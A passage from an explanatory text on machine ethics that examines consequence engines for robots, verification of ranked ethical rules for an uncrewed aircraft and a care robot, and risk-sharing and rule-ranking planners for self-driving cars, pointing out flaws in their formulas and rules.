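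Faster computers can run more simulations in the same time, and separate machines can share the work. But planning two actions in a row would mean simulating 900 combinations instead of 30. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, call a search through every sequence impractical. Looking further ahead also helps only if the predictions stay accurate. The 2014 engine assumed that the person would continue in a straight line at the same speed. It could correct this prediction every half second, but a worker who turns back for a dropped tool may by then have moved too far for the correction to help.

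Short forecasts can also miss harm that builds up slowly. A delivery robot might pass every check while driving slightly too close to the same workstation hundreds of times a day. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that consequence engines judge single actions or short plans, and proposes tracking a machine's accumulated deviation from acceptable behaviour.

Caution also slows the robot down. Blum, Winfield and Hafner had a robot cross a corridor full of other robots and heavily penalised any action that would bring it within 22 cm of one. Scientific American reports that the crossing took 50 per cent longer than when the robot drove straight through without predicting. The other robots in that experiment made no predictions. When researchers later let two predicting robots approach each other, they sometimes got stuck moving to the same side, as people do on a pavement, according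 to Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment*. A factory with dozens of such robots would need a rule for which one gives way.

None of these experiments shows how the robots would behave in situations that their designers left out. The 2014 robot's map was fixed in its software, so it could not respond to a change in its surroundings. Nallur sees no way to check such a robot's behaviour other than careful and expensive experiments.

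The harm scores need the same scrutiny. The rule in the hole example would wreck the robot to reduce a person's danger from 2 to 1. This is acceptable for an e-puck but not for a machine carrying molten metal, whose crash could injure others. The humanoid's scoring has a less obvious flaw. It rates safety from 0 to 1 according to the distance *d*, in metres, from the danger:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

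If the person's safety is above 0.75, the action's value depends on the robot's own safety and on any order it has received. Otherwise the value is the person's safety. Suppose there is no order. An action that leaves the person 30 cm from the danger has a value of 0.62, while one that keeps the person safe but leaves the robot 20 cm from the danger has a value of at most 0.38. The layer would choose the first action, although Vanderelst and Winfield meant human safety to come first. This problem did not appear in their four experiments. A designer could fix it by adding a large constant to the value of every action that keeps the person safe.

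Factories also have safety functions that would override a consequence engine. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* holds that AI must not replace a robot's certified safety functions, and that the emergency stop must work independently of it. *Balancing safety and efficiency in large-scale HRC* describes a design with two safety layers. One pauses the robot when it predicts a likely collision, and the other stops the robot whenever a person is too close, regardless of the prediction. The second layer protects workers if the prediction is wrong or the score has been hacked.

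But that stop would also prevent the rescue that Winfield and colleagues demonstrated, because their robot saves people by driving into their path. Even with an unconditional stop, the engine could still slow the robot early, choose a wider route or sound an alarm. According to *A methodological framework and experimental protocol for proactive human–robot collaboration*, current standards allow physical contact only in a mode that limits the robot's power and force, and they do not fully address robots that act on predictions. A light, slow robot might therefore be allowed to block a worker's way to a hazard. To let a heavier robot do so, its designers would have to write an exception into the stop and show that a wrong prediction could not trigger that exception.

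## Checking ethical rules by computer before use: an aircraft and a care robot

The harm scores in a consequence engine are hard to check except by experiment, but a computer can check explicit ethical rules before anyone uses the machine. Researchers have done this for an uncrewed aircraft that must choose between bad emergency plans, and for a home-care robot whose duties can conflict with its user's wishes. They proved that the aircraft's software obeys its ranking of principles, but for the robot they looked mainly for faults in the rules themselves.

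### An aircraft that ranks its emergency plans

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes software for an uncrewed aircraft that uses ethical reasoning only as a fallback. In normal flight, the software follows plans that programmers wrote and checked in advance against the Rules of the Air, the code that pilots must obey. If none of these plans fits the situation, or the one it tried is not working, the software requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical principles it might break, and the software uses these labels to choose one.

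Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe an earlier version in detail in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They start from four general principles: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, and do not damage property. Harming people is the most serious violation and damaging property the least. Designers then write and rank specific principles for each phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air but dangerous on the ground.

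To compare two plans, the software ignores any principle that both would break. It then finds the most serious remaining violation in each plan and chooses the plan where that violation is less serious. If these violations are equally serious, it chooses the plan with fewer violations.

In one example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and an airport worker has strayed into the area on the right. The planner offers three plans. Ethical violations are ranked, and a higher rank means a more serious violation.

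| Plan | What the aircraft might damage or hit (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Itself (1), a person (3) |
| Go straight on | A crewed aircraft (4) |

Turning left and turning right would both risk damage to the aircraft, so the software ignores the principle against such damage when it compares them. Hitting the lights (rank 2) is less serious than hitting a person (rank 3), so left is better than right. Left is also better than straight on, where the worst violation has rank 4, so the aircraft turns left.

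In another example, the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe place to land. It can choose a field with people in it (worst rank 5), a field with power lines (4) or an empty public road (4). Landing on the road or among the power lines would risk damage to critical infrastructure and break a rule against low flying, so these violations don't affect the choice between them. Landing among the power lines would also endanger the aircraft and objects on the ground, so the software chooses the road.

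With this ranking, designers do not have to decide how many broken lights are as bad as one injured person, because no number of lesser violations can outweigh a more serious one. But the software checks only whether a plan might break a principle, not how likely or how severe the harm would be. It treats a field with one person in a far corner the same as a crowded one. The aircraft would also choose a plan that is certain to damage a power line over one with a tiny risk of hitting that person.

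### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues used model checking, a kind of formal verification in which a tool explores every sequence of events that a model allows and tests whether a stated property always holds. Their tool checks the code that the aircraft would run, not a separate description of that code. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that this checking happens before the software is used, so it does not slow the software down in operation.

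Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a set of lecture slides, lists three ways in which the team varied the situation:

- They gave the software unnamed plans with every possible combination of violations, and checked that it always chose the least unethical one.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available. The aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in.
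- They fixed the available plans but varied whether each one worked, and again checked that the software always chose the least unethical option.

The earlier paper gives figures for a test of the third kind, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps approaching. The software then turns left, which breaks a rule of rank 2. If that fails too, it returns to base, which risks a collision with another aircraft (4). It chooses this over an emergency landing, which carries the same risk and adds two lesser violations.

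The tool checked every order in which these plans might succeed or fail. It proved that whenever the chosen plan broke a principle, every untried alternative broke one at least as serious. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer and involved only 54 states. Dennis and colleagues left open how well the method would work on larger problems.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong ranks

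The 2016 paper claims only that the aircraft chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". A belief here is a fact that the software has recorded, usually from a sensor. Suppose the cameras in the brake failure example miss the person on the right. The planner then labels the right turn only with damage to the aircraft (1), so it ranks that turn above the left turn, which would break lights. The aircraft turns right and hits the person. The proof still holds, because the software chose the best plan according to the labels it had.

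The proof also depends on the planner. In the early version, the researchers wrote the emergency plans and their labels by hand for each example, so the tests do not show whether a real planner would find the left turn or label it correctly. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) suggests checking the ethical reasoning separately from the parts that supply its evidence. The aircraft's designers could then test its cameras by ordinary means and use the proof only for the choice between plans.

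Model checkers can account for some uncertainty. Dennis mentions a tool that calculated the probability of a person falling into a hole despite a robot's attempts to prevent it. But such a calculation needs error rates, which may be unknown for a rare emergency.

Dennis and colleagues also assumed that the designers know every phase of flight in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two phases overlapped, the software might have no way to compare a principle from one phase's ranking with a principle from the other's. *Formal Raising* (2026) mentions a newer approach by Ghosh and Smith that accounts for changing surroundings and multiple machines. They demonstrated it on an uncrewed aircraft.

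The ranking itself can also be wrong. In the earlier paper's printed code for the brake failure, the ranks are the reverse of those in the text, with damaging the aircraft ranked 4 and hitting the crewed aircraft ranked 1. This is probably an error in the printed code, since the paper reports that the aircraft turned left. But under the same comparison rule, an aircraft that used those ranks would drive straight into the crewed one, and the model checker would correctly report that it had followed its ranking.

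### A smart home that would not evacuate

One possible safeguard is to show the rules to the people they affect and ask for their approval. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) explain why they consider this insufficient. They were part of a team that programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. The principle permits an action with both good and bad effects only if the good outweighs the bad, nobody intends the bad effect, and the bad effect is not the means of achieving the good one.

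The home could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. The developers gave lighting a value of −1, because it uses energy, and people's safety a value of +10. In a fire at night, people needed the lights to see their way out. Switching on the lights and evacuating had a total value of +9, but the principle ruled this out because it used a bad effect, having the lights on, as the means of getting people out. The home therefore did not tell people to evacuate.

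Each part of this model looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. The developers could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the energy use as a side effect of having the lights on, so that it no longer counts as a means of escape.

They conclude that designers need two kinds of check. One establishes that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, as with the aircraft. The other tests the rules in situations where people agree on the right answer. For example, the home should always evacuate in a fire, day or night. Such checks can expose bad rules, but only in situations that somebody thought to describe.

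### From a principle to a rule for a care robot

Researchers have developed SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural), a more systematic way to write and test such rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on ALMI, a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI helps its user cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help if the user falls or there is a fire. Its developers defined these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

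The designers first list what the robot can sense and do. They then meet with a wider group, which may include lawyers, ethicists, sociologists, regulators and users, to discuss which principles matter. A principle such as respect for autonomy is too vague to program, so the group looks for a more concrete stand-in, or proxy. For ALMI, one proxy was the user's assent to a call for help, which the robot can check by asking and using speech recognition. The group can then write a rule about when the robot may call.

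The rules use a small formal language that resembles English. One of ALMI's rules is "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". Names that start with an uppercase letter are events, such as an alarm or an action by the robot. Names that start with a lowercase letter are measures, which are facts the robot can look up when needed. The "unless" part is an exception clause, and a rule can have several. If more than one applies, the robot follows the last.

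The word "unless" can make a rule ambiguous. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, discuss a rule that a robot should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. They argue that, strictly, this specifies only what happens when the user is dressed, although most people would also take it to mean that the curtains stay shut when the user is undressed. The full rule therefore adds that if the user is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens the curtains.

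### When two rules conflict

Suppose, as an invented example, that a home robot has these two rules:

- **Fire rule:** when SmokeDetected then CallFireService within 2 minutes
- **Privacy rule:** when UserForbidsCalls then not CallFireService within 60 minutes

At 14:00 the user forbids outside calls, and at 14:20 the robot detects smoke. The fire rule requires a call by 14:22, but the privacy rule bans calls until 15:00, so the robot must break one of them.

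The obvious repair is to add "unless smokePresent" to the privacy rule. But if the robot reads that condition only once, when the user forbids calls, there is no smoke yet and the ban lasts the full hour. The clause works if the robot applies the rule afresh every minute:

- **Revised privacy rule:** when MinutePasses and callsForbidden then not CallFireService within 1 minute unless smokePresent

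Each ban now lasts only a minute, and the robot does not renew it once there is smoke. If smoke appears at 14:20:30, the current ban ends at 14:21, which leaves the robot a minute and a half to make the call. The exception clause only lifts the ban, so the duty to call still comes from the fire rule.

Calinescu and colleagues found a similar conflict in ALMI's rules. The robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call within four minutes of finding its user on the floor, but if the user does not assent, it must not call until four minutes have passed. Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must call by 12:03 but must not call before 12:04.

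One repair Calinescu and colleagues suggest is to shorten the ban to one minute, so that it always ends before the fire call is due. This removes the conflict, but after a minute no rule would stop the robot from calling about the fall despite the user's refusal. A renewable ban with an exception for smoke would respect the refusal for longer and still allow the fire call.

### The faults that the tools look for

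The checking tools also look for faults other than conflicts:

- **Redundancy:** a rule adds nothing to the others. If ALMI had another rule that required a call within five minutes of a smoke alarm, it would be redundant, because the robot must already call within two.
- **Insufficiency, or a gap:** the robot can obey every rule and still do something harmful. ALMI's rules, for example, would let it remind the user to start cooking while the smoke alarm is sounding.
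- **Over-restriction:** the rules prevent something that the robot is supposed to do.

Calinescu and colleagues found a serious case of over-restriction in ALMI. An unconscious person cannot assent to a call, so the robot would have treated silence as a refusal. The revised rule bans the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. Designers must therefore add a way for the robot to check responsiveness, such as asking whether the user is all right and watching for a reaction.

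A toolkit called SLEEC-TK compares the rules in pairs. It translates each rule into a description of the sequences of events and clock ticks that the rule allows. A model checker then explores what happens when the robot must follow both rules. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other.

LEGOS-SLEEC examines the whole set of rules at once. It turns them into logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that looks for a way to make all the formulas true, to check whether a certain history of events is possible. To find gaps in the rules, the designers list undesirable events, and the solver looks for a history in which one of them happens even though the robot obeys every rule. To check whether the rules are too restrictive, the designers list things the robot must be able to do. If the solver proves that the rules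 make one of these impossible, the tool uses the proof to identify the rules responsible.

This method can catch problems that involve three or more rules, which comparing rules in pairs may miss. But it finds only the gaps that somebody has thought to list. If nobody mentions cooking during a smoke alarm, for example, the tool will not report that gap. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know when a set of rules is sufficient.

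Designers can also check a model of the robot against the finished rules. Calinescu and colleagues give an example design in which ALMI finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. The tool produced a sequence of events in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot took five minutes to call for help, one more than the rule allows. The engineers would then have to change the design. But the check counts time only from when the robot registers a fall. If its camera misses the fall, the four minutes never start, so leaving the user on the floor doesn't break the rule.

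### Can non-engineers use the tools?

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine real projects in healthcare, transport and the environment, some at the design stage and others in use. For each project, one or two technical experts worked with one to four people from other fields to write the rules.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with eight people: two engineers and six specialists from medicine, law, ethics, philosophy, psychology and safety analysis. The participants received descriptions of what systems could do and wrote 233 rules for those systems. With the tool, they found 40 faults, or about one for every six rules, so groups of experts evidently write flawed rules quite often.

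The participants also had trouble with the tool. It did not flag typing errors or undefined events, so they had to guess what was wrong. When it reported a conflict, it listed the value of every measure at every moment, although only a few of these values mattered. Kolyakov and colleagues therefore added error checking and automatic completion, and cut the reports down to the relevant facts.

They tested the new version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each participant resolved one conflict and one gap with the old version and one of each with the new. The cases came from ALMI, a forest protection system, a health monitor and a system that checks whether drivers are paying attention. All four were faster with the new version. On average, they took 43 per cent less time to resolve a conflict and 52 per cent less to resolve a gap.

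With only four participants, these averages are uncertain. Each person also worked on different cases with the two versions, so some of the difference may come from the cases. On ALMI's conflict, the doctor, who used the old version, was faster than both people who used the new one. For gaps, the new version lists existing rules that mention the same events. This helped more when it listed three rules, as for the health monitor, than when it listed nine, as for the forest system.

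The experiment measured how quickly people resolved the faults the tool had found, but not whether their new rules were better for the people affected. A repair can remove a fault the tool found and still give the user less protection, as ALMI's shortened ban shows.

### Rules with degrees

SLEEC rules normally treat a condition as either true or false, but being dressed or distressed is a matter of degree. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) rewrite the curtain rule in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. The robot still either opens the curtains or leaves them shut, but it first calculates the degree to which each condition is true.

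For clothing, the user gives each type of garment a score and sets a threshold. In one example, a top scores 0.4, trousers 0.5 and a dress 1, and the threshold is 0.8. A user wearing a top and trousers scores 0.9, so they count as dressed.

The published procedure counts each distinct score only once, so that several pairs of socks do not make someone dressed, but this can produce odd results. A user who gave tops and trousers 0.5 each would count as undressed while wearing both, because the procedure would add 0.5 only once. If the user lowered the score for tops to 0.4, the total would rise to 0.9 and the user would count as dressed.

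To estimate distress, the robot uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It sorts each into three overlapping categories, such as low, medium and high. This gives 81 combinations, and for each one somebody must write a rule that assigns a low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) level of distress. A person can partly fit several combinations at once, so the robot takes a weighted average:

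distress = Σ(*w* × *D*) / Σ*w*

Here *D* is the level that a rule assigns, and *w* is how well the person fits that rule, which is the lowest of the four degrees of fit. If an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them only if the result is above 0.6. In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the result is 0.635, so the robot opens the curtains.

Assadi and Inverardi describe results above 0.6 as mainly high distress, but the formula can give such a result when the high rules have less than half the weight. If only medium and high rules apply, and the high ones have a share *h* of the total weight, the result is 0.5 + 0.3*h*, which passes 0.6 when *h* is more than a third. With a result of 0.635, *h* is 45 per cent, so the robot treats the user as highly distressed even though the medium rules have more weight.

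The fuzzy version can take borderline cases into account, but people will find it harder to predict. Under the original rule, a carer can predict what the robot will do by knowing whether the user is dressed and highly distressed, whereas the fuzzy version would also require the vital signs, the boundaries of each category and all 81 rules. If a slightly faster heartbeat raised *h* from 32 to 35 per cent, the result would rise from 0.596 to 0.605 and the curtains would open. The original rule also needs a cut-off for "highly distressed", but designers could choose one that a carer can observe. Assadi and Inverardi report no trial with a robot or its users.

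Designers can still check fuzzy rules for some faults. *fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) describes a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental state, estimates the risk, and then accepts the refusal or tries again, either later or at once. Dyoub and Lisi turned the robot's 12 rules into a diagram of every step from one state to the next and found no missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules.

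However, Dyoub and Lisi's diagram starts only from cases in which each rating fits a single category. If categories overlap, an illness could be partly low and partly medium in severity. If the patient's mental state were also bad, one rule would indicate low risk, to respect autonomy, and another would indicate high risk, to prevent harm. Their check was meant to rule out such clashes between principles.

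They also propose a test of whether the robot's decisions are acceptable when people disagree about ethics. They wrote down what a patient advocate, a doctor and a hospital ethics board would each expect the robot to do. The advocate gives priority to autonomy, the doctor to preventing harm, and the board tries to balance the two. The robot passes if, in every case, its decision and its reasons are close enough to what at least one of them expects. This avoids treating one view as the only correct one, but the test is lenient, because a robot could follow the doctor's view with one patient and the advocate's with the next and still pass.

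## Driving software that ranks rules or shares out risk

A self-driving car's software chooses a speed and a position on the road many times a second, and each choice changes how likely somebody is to get hurt. Some researchers make these choices explicit by having the car estimate the risk to each road user and share it out fairly. Others rank the driving rules, so that a less important rule yields to a more important one.

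### Why "whom should the car hit?" is a poor specification

Public debate about driverless cars has often centred on the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the driving version, a car can no longer avoid a crash and must hit one person or group instead of another. An answer would help designers little, because the dilemma assumes that who will die on each path is known, whereas a real car can only estimate where people will move and how badly a collision would hurt them. The dilemma also starts in the final second, after the car's choice of speed and lane has left it without a good option.

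Those earlier choices also distribute risk. In Menon and Alexander's example, a car edges away from a truck and towards a smaller car. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, likewise treats the distance a car keeps from others as a decision about which distribution of risk is fair.

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) think a car can satisfy every road user's claim to safety at once in regular driving, and that claims compete only in abnormal conditions, such as an unavoidable collision or a risky manoeuvre. This is plausible on an open highway, but on a narrow street, leaving more room on one side of the car means leaving less on the other. The car could make both sides safer by slowing down, but then its designers have to decide how much delay the extra safety is worth.

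In surveys published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp point out in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that this gives manufacturers an incentive to build cars that put their passengers first. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment from MIT, people around the world chose whom to spare in imaginary crashes. They generally preferred to spare the larger group and the young, but Suryana, Calvert and colleagues note in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) that preferences varied significantly between cultures.

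These results do not determine how the software should be designed. People answered differently as citizens and as passengers, so a designer would still have to decide which answer counts. A popular preference may also be unlawful. German law, for example, does not let a car weigh lives by age. The survey scenarios also made it certain who would die, so they did not measure how much risk people would accept for themselves or impose on others.

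### Would a well-built car ever face the dilemma?

Many engineers think the dilemma should never arise. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) reports that engineers at Alphabet's X division think a car will face the dilemma only if somebody has already made a mistake. One of them, Andrew Chatham, said their cars had encountered nothing close to it in millions of automated miles. David Twohig, who has worked for the driverless-car company Waymo, went further in August 2026. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reports that he calls the dilemma a myth because, in theory, a driverless car would always be able to prevent an accident.

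Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, had already answered this objection. Even a car with perfect sensors and almost instant reactions cannot stop other people from making mistakes. A car waiting at a red light with cars on every side cannot escape a distracted truck driver approaching from behind. Goodall's figures also suggest that a few million miles of driving prove little. US vehicles averaged about 65 million miles per fatal crash in 2009, so a small fleet could easily go years without meeting a deadly emergency.

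The truck example shows only that crashes will happen, while another of Goodall's examples shows that the car will have to choose between people. A car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past would probably end in a worse crash than hitting the bus head-on, but there is a small chance that the bus will return to its lane in time.

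Goodall suggests scoring each path by its expected harm, where *s*(*x*) is the severity of outcome *x*:

score = Σ *s*(*x*) × *P*(*x* | path)

Estimating the probabilities is the hardest technical problem, and setting the severities is the hardest moral one. In the table, the severities are invented and the bus has a 10 per cent chance of getting back in time.

| Path | Severity of a crash for the car | Severity of a crash for the bus | Score, counting only the car | Score, counting everyone |
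|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the bridge | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Squeeze past | 8 | 8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |

The programmer decides what the car does by choosing whose injuries the software counts. The car hits the bus if the software counts only injuries to the car's passengers, and drives off the bridge if it counts everyone's.

In practice, the car may have fewer options. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that interest in the dilemma is misplaced, given how cars handle and how little information they would have. Tyres have limited grip, and swerving leaves less of it for braking. If braking in a straight line were always best, the car would not have to choose whom to hit. But Goodall notes that, at highway speeds, combining braking with swerving is often more effective.

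In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars, researchers discuss key ethical questions self-driving cars present*, Stephen Zoepf, who ran the university's centre for automotive research, calls the trolley debate unproductive. He thinks it is more important to ask how much risk society would accept from driverless cars.

### A planner that shares out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp put Zoepf's question into their software as a number, the maximum acceptable risk. Their planner generates many possible paths from the car's current position and estimates the risk to every road user on each one. It rejects paths whose risk exceeds the maximum unless it has no alternative. It then takes the path that scores best, follows it for one time step and plans again. The maximum could, for example, keep a car from overtaking cyclists when it can stay behind them.

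Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts where other road users are likely to go. To estimate the harm, the planner first calculates how much a collision would change each party's speed. If A and B have masses *m* and speeds *v*, and collide at an angle *α*, the change for A is:

Δ*v*(A) = *m*(B) / (*m*(A) + *m*(B)) × √(*v*(A)² + *v*(B)² − 2*v*(A)*v*(B) cos *α*)

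If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the formula gives a change of about 48 km/h for the pedestrian and 2 km/h for the car. The planner converts this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

harm = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*(area)))

The last constant depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from US crash data on serious injuries, separately for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage. The risk to each person changes along a path, so the planner uses the highest value.

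If at least one path meets all the requirements, the planner adds up its costs for risk, comfort and travel time. If none does, it considers only risk. The risk cost is:

risk cost = *w*(B)*J*(B) + *w*(E)*J*(E) + *w*(M)*J*(M) − *w*(B)*J*(R)

Each *w* is a weight that designers choose. With *n* road users, and *R*ᵢ as the risk to road user *i*, the four terms are:

- **Total risk:** *J*(B) = Σ*R*ᵢ / *n*, the average risk per person.
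- **Equality:** *J*(E) = the average difference in risk, |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|, over all pairs of people.
- **The worst-off:** *J*(M) = (the greatest harm to any one person)^*γ*, where *γ* is at least 1.
- **Responsibility:** *J*(R) = Σ*r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ runs from 0 to just under 1 and is higher for people more responsible for the danger.

People count as more responsible if they break traffic rules, drive heavy vehicles or had more room to avoid the collision. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. They accept that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for their life, and that a car has limited information to tell them apart. Because the planner ignores age, a child who chases a ball into the road might also count as responsible.

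Another problem with the printed formulas is that the total-risk term divides each person's risk by *n*, but the responsibility term does not. If there are three road users and one has an *r* of 0.5, the total-risk term adds a third of that person's risk to the cost, and the responsibility term subtracts half of it. Together, the two terms lower the cost when the planner puts that person in more danger, which Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly wanted to prevent. Dividing the responsibility term by *n* would fix this.

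The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They weighted the ethical planner's principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

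Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Planners that took risk into account made everyone safer than the standard planner did. Under the ethical planner, the car itself faced about as much risk as under the selfish planner, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced significantly less.

The simulated accidents broadly confirmed this pattern, except that pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this exception to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. So the evidence that the planner protects the most vulnerable people comes mainly from its own risk estimates. Those estimates included only uncertainty about where others would go, and left out other uncertainties such as the chance that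 a sensor misses someone.

### Three people and two paths

The planner's principles can conflict even in a simple case, such as when three people are near a car that can take either of two paths. Path A exposes each person to a risk of 0.02, while Path B exposes one person to a risk of 0.05 and the others to none.

| Measure | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.06 | 0.05 | B |
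| Average difference between people | 0 | 0.033 | A |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.02 | 0.05 | A |

The planner would choose B if it minimised total risk, and A if it equalised risk or protected the person most at risk. If it used only the total-risk and equality terms, with equal weights, it would choose A, which has the lower score (0.02, against 0.05 for B). It would still choose A if the equality term had only a little over a tenth of the weight of the total-risk term.

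The equality term can also make the planner choose a path that is worse for someone and better for nobody. Suppose path C exposes two people to a risk of 0.05 and the third to none, while path D exposes all three to 0.05. With the same equal weights, C scores 0.067 and D scores 0.05, so the planner chooses D, which has the lower score. Philosophers call this levelling down. Designers can prevent it by giving equality less than half the weight of total risk.

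Unlike the last row of the table, the planner's worst-off term depends only on how severe the harm would be, not how likely. Suppose each person on path A has a 2.5 per cent chance of a harm of 0.8, and the endangered person on path B has a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 0.5. The risks are still 0.02 and 0.05, but the worst-off term now favours B. With equal weights for all three terms and *γ* set to 1, the total is 0.82 for A and 0.55 for B, where lower is better.

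Raising the exponent *γ* shrinks the harm figures, which would otherwise dominate the result because they are so much larger than the risks. In this example, the planner chooses B if *γ* is 15 and A if it is 16. Geisslinger and colleagues want road users to agree on the weights and the maximum acceptable risk. They would also need to explain what *γ* does, because most people affected by it would never hear of it.

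### Ranking the rules of the road

Designers who rank rules, as was done for the uncrewed aircraft, do not need to choose weights. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method its authors used at the driverless-car company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of driving rules with an order of priority. The rules may come from traffic law, local culture or customers' expectations, according to *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which also uses the method.

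Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a path would violate it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule can multiply the time spent above the limit by the excess speed, so that a car that has to speed does so as little as possible. A rule against hurting people can measure the kinetic energy a collision would transfer to human bodies. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. Even if every path is terrible, the car has to take the least bad one.

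Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks part of the car's lane. The car has four options, listed from the shortest path to the longest.

| Path | Blocked? | Too close to the vehicle? | Crosses the lane line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the vehicle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | Yes | No |
| Cross the line slightly | No | No | Yes |
| Cross the line by more | No | No | Yes |

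Censi and colleagues used their planning software to steer a car past an obstacle under two rankings of the same rules. Getting past the obstacle ranked highest and keeping the path short ranked lowest. When keeping a safe distance outranked staying in the lane, the car crossed the line slightly, because crossing further would have made the path longer without any benefit. When they swapped those two rules, the car stayed in its lane and passed close to the obstacle. If a regulator leaves these two rules unranked, each manufacturer can choose their order.

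In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s, and the researchers limited its braking so that it could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When the researchers gave the highest priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, it stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle that was driving against the traffic.

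This ranking reduces the manufacturer's liability but makes the crash more severe. One argument for it is fairness, since the people in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong. But if fault always comes first, a gentle bump that is the car's fault counts as worse than a fatal crash that is not. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their illustrative rulebook and want public debate and regulation, not engineers, to settle the priorities for safety and liability.

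Strict ranking can also produce odd results with minor rules. If safe distance outranks lane keeping, and the car would pass a parked vehicle with 1 cm too little room, it will cross the line to gain that centimetre. Designers can reduce this problem by giving two rules the same rank and combining them into a weighted sum, but they then have to choose weights, as in the risk-sharing planner. They still need forecasts, because a rulebook compares predictions of how everyone on the road will move.

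In 2019, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. A new rule at the bottom of the rulebook only affects the choice between paths that the existing rules leave open, but one added higher up can reverse choices that engineers have already tested.

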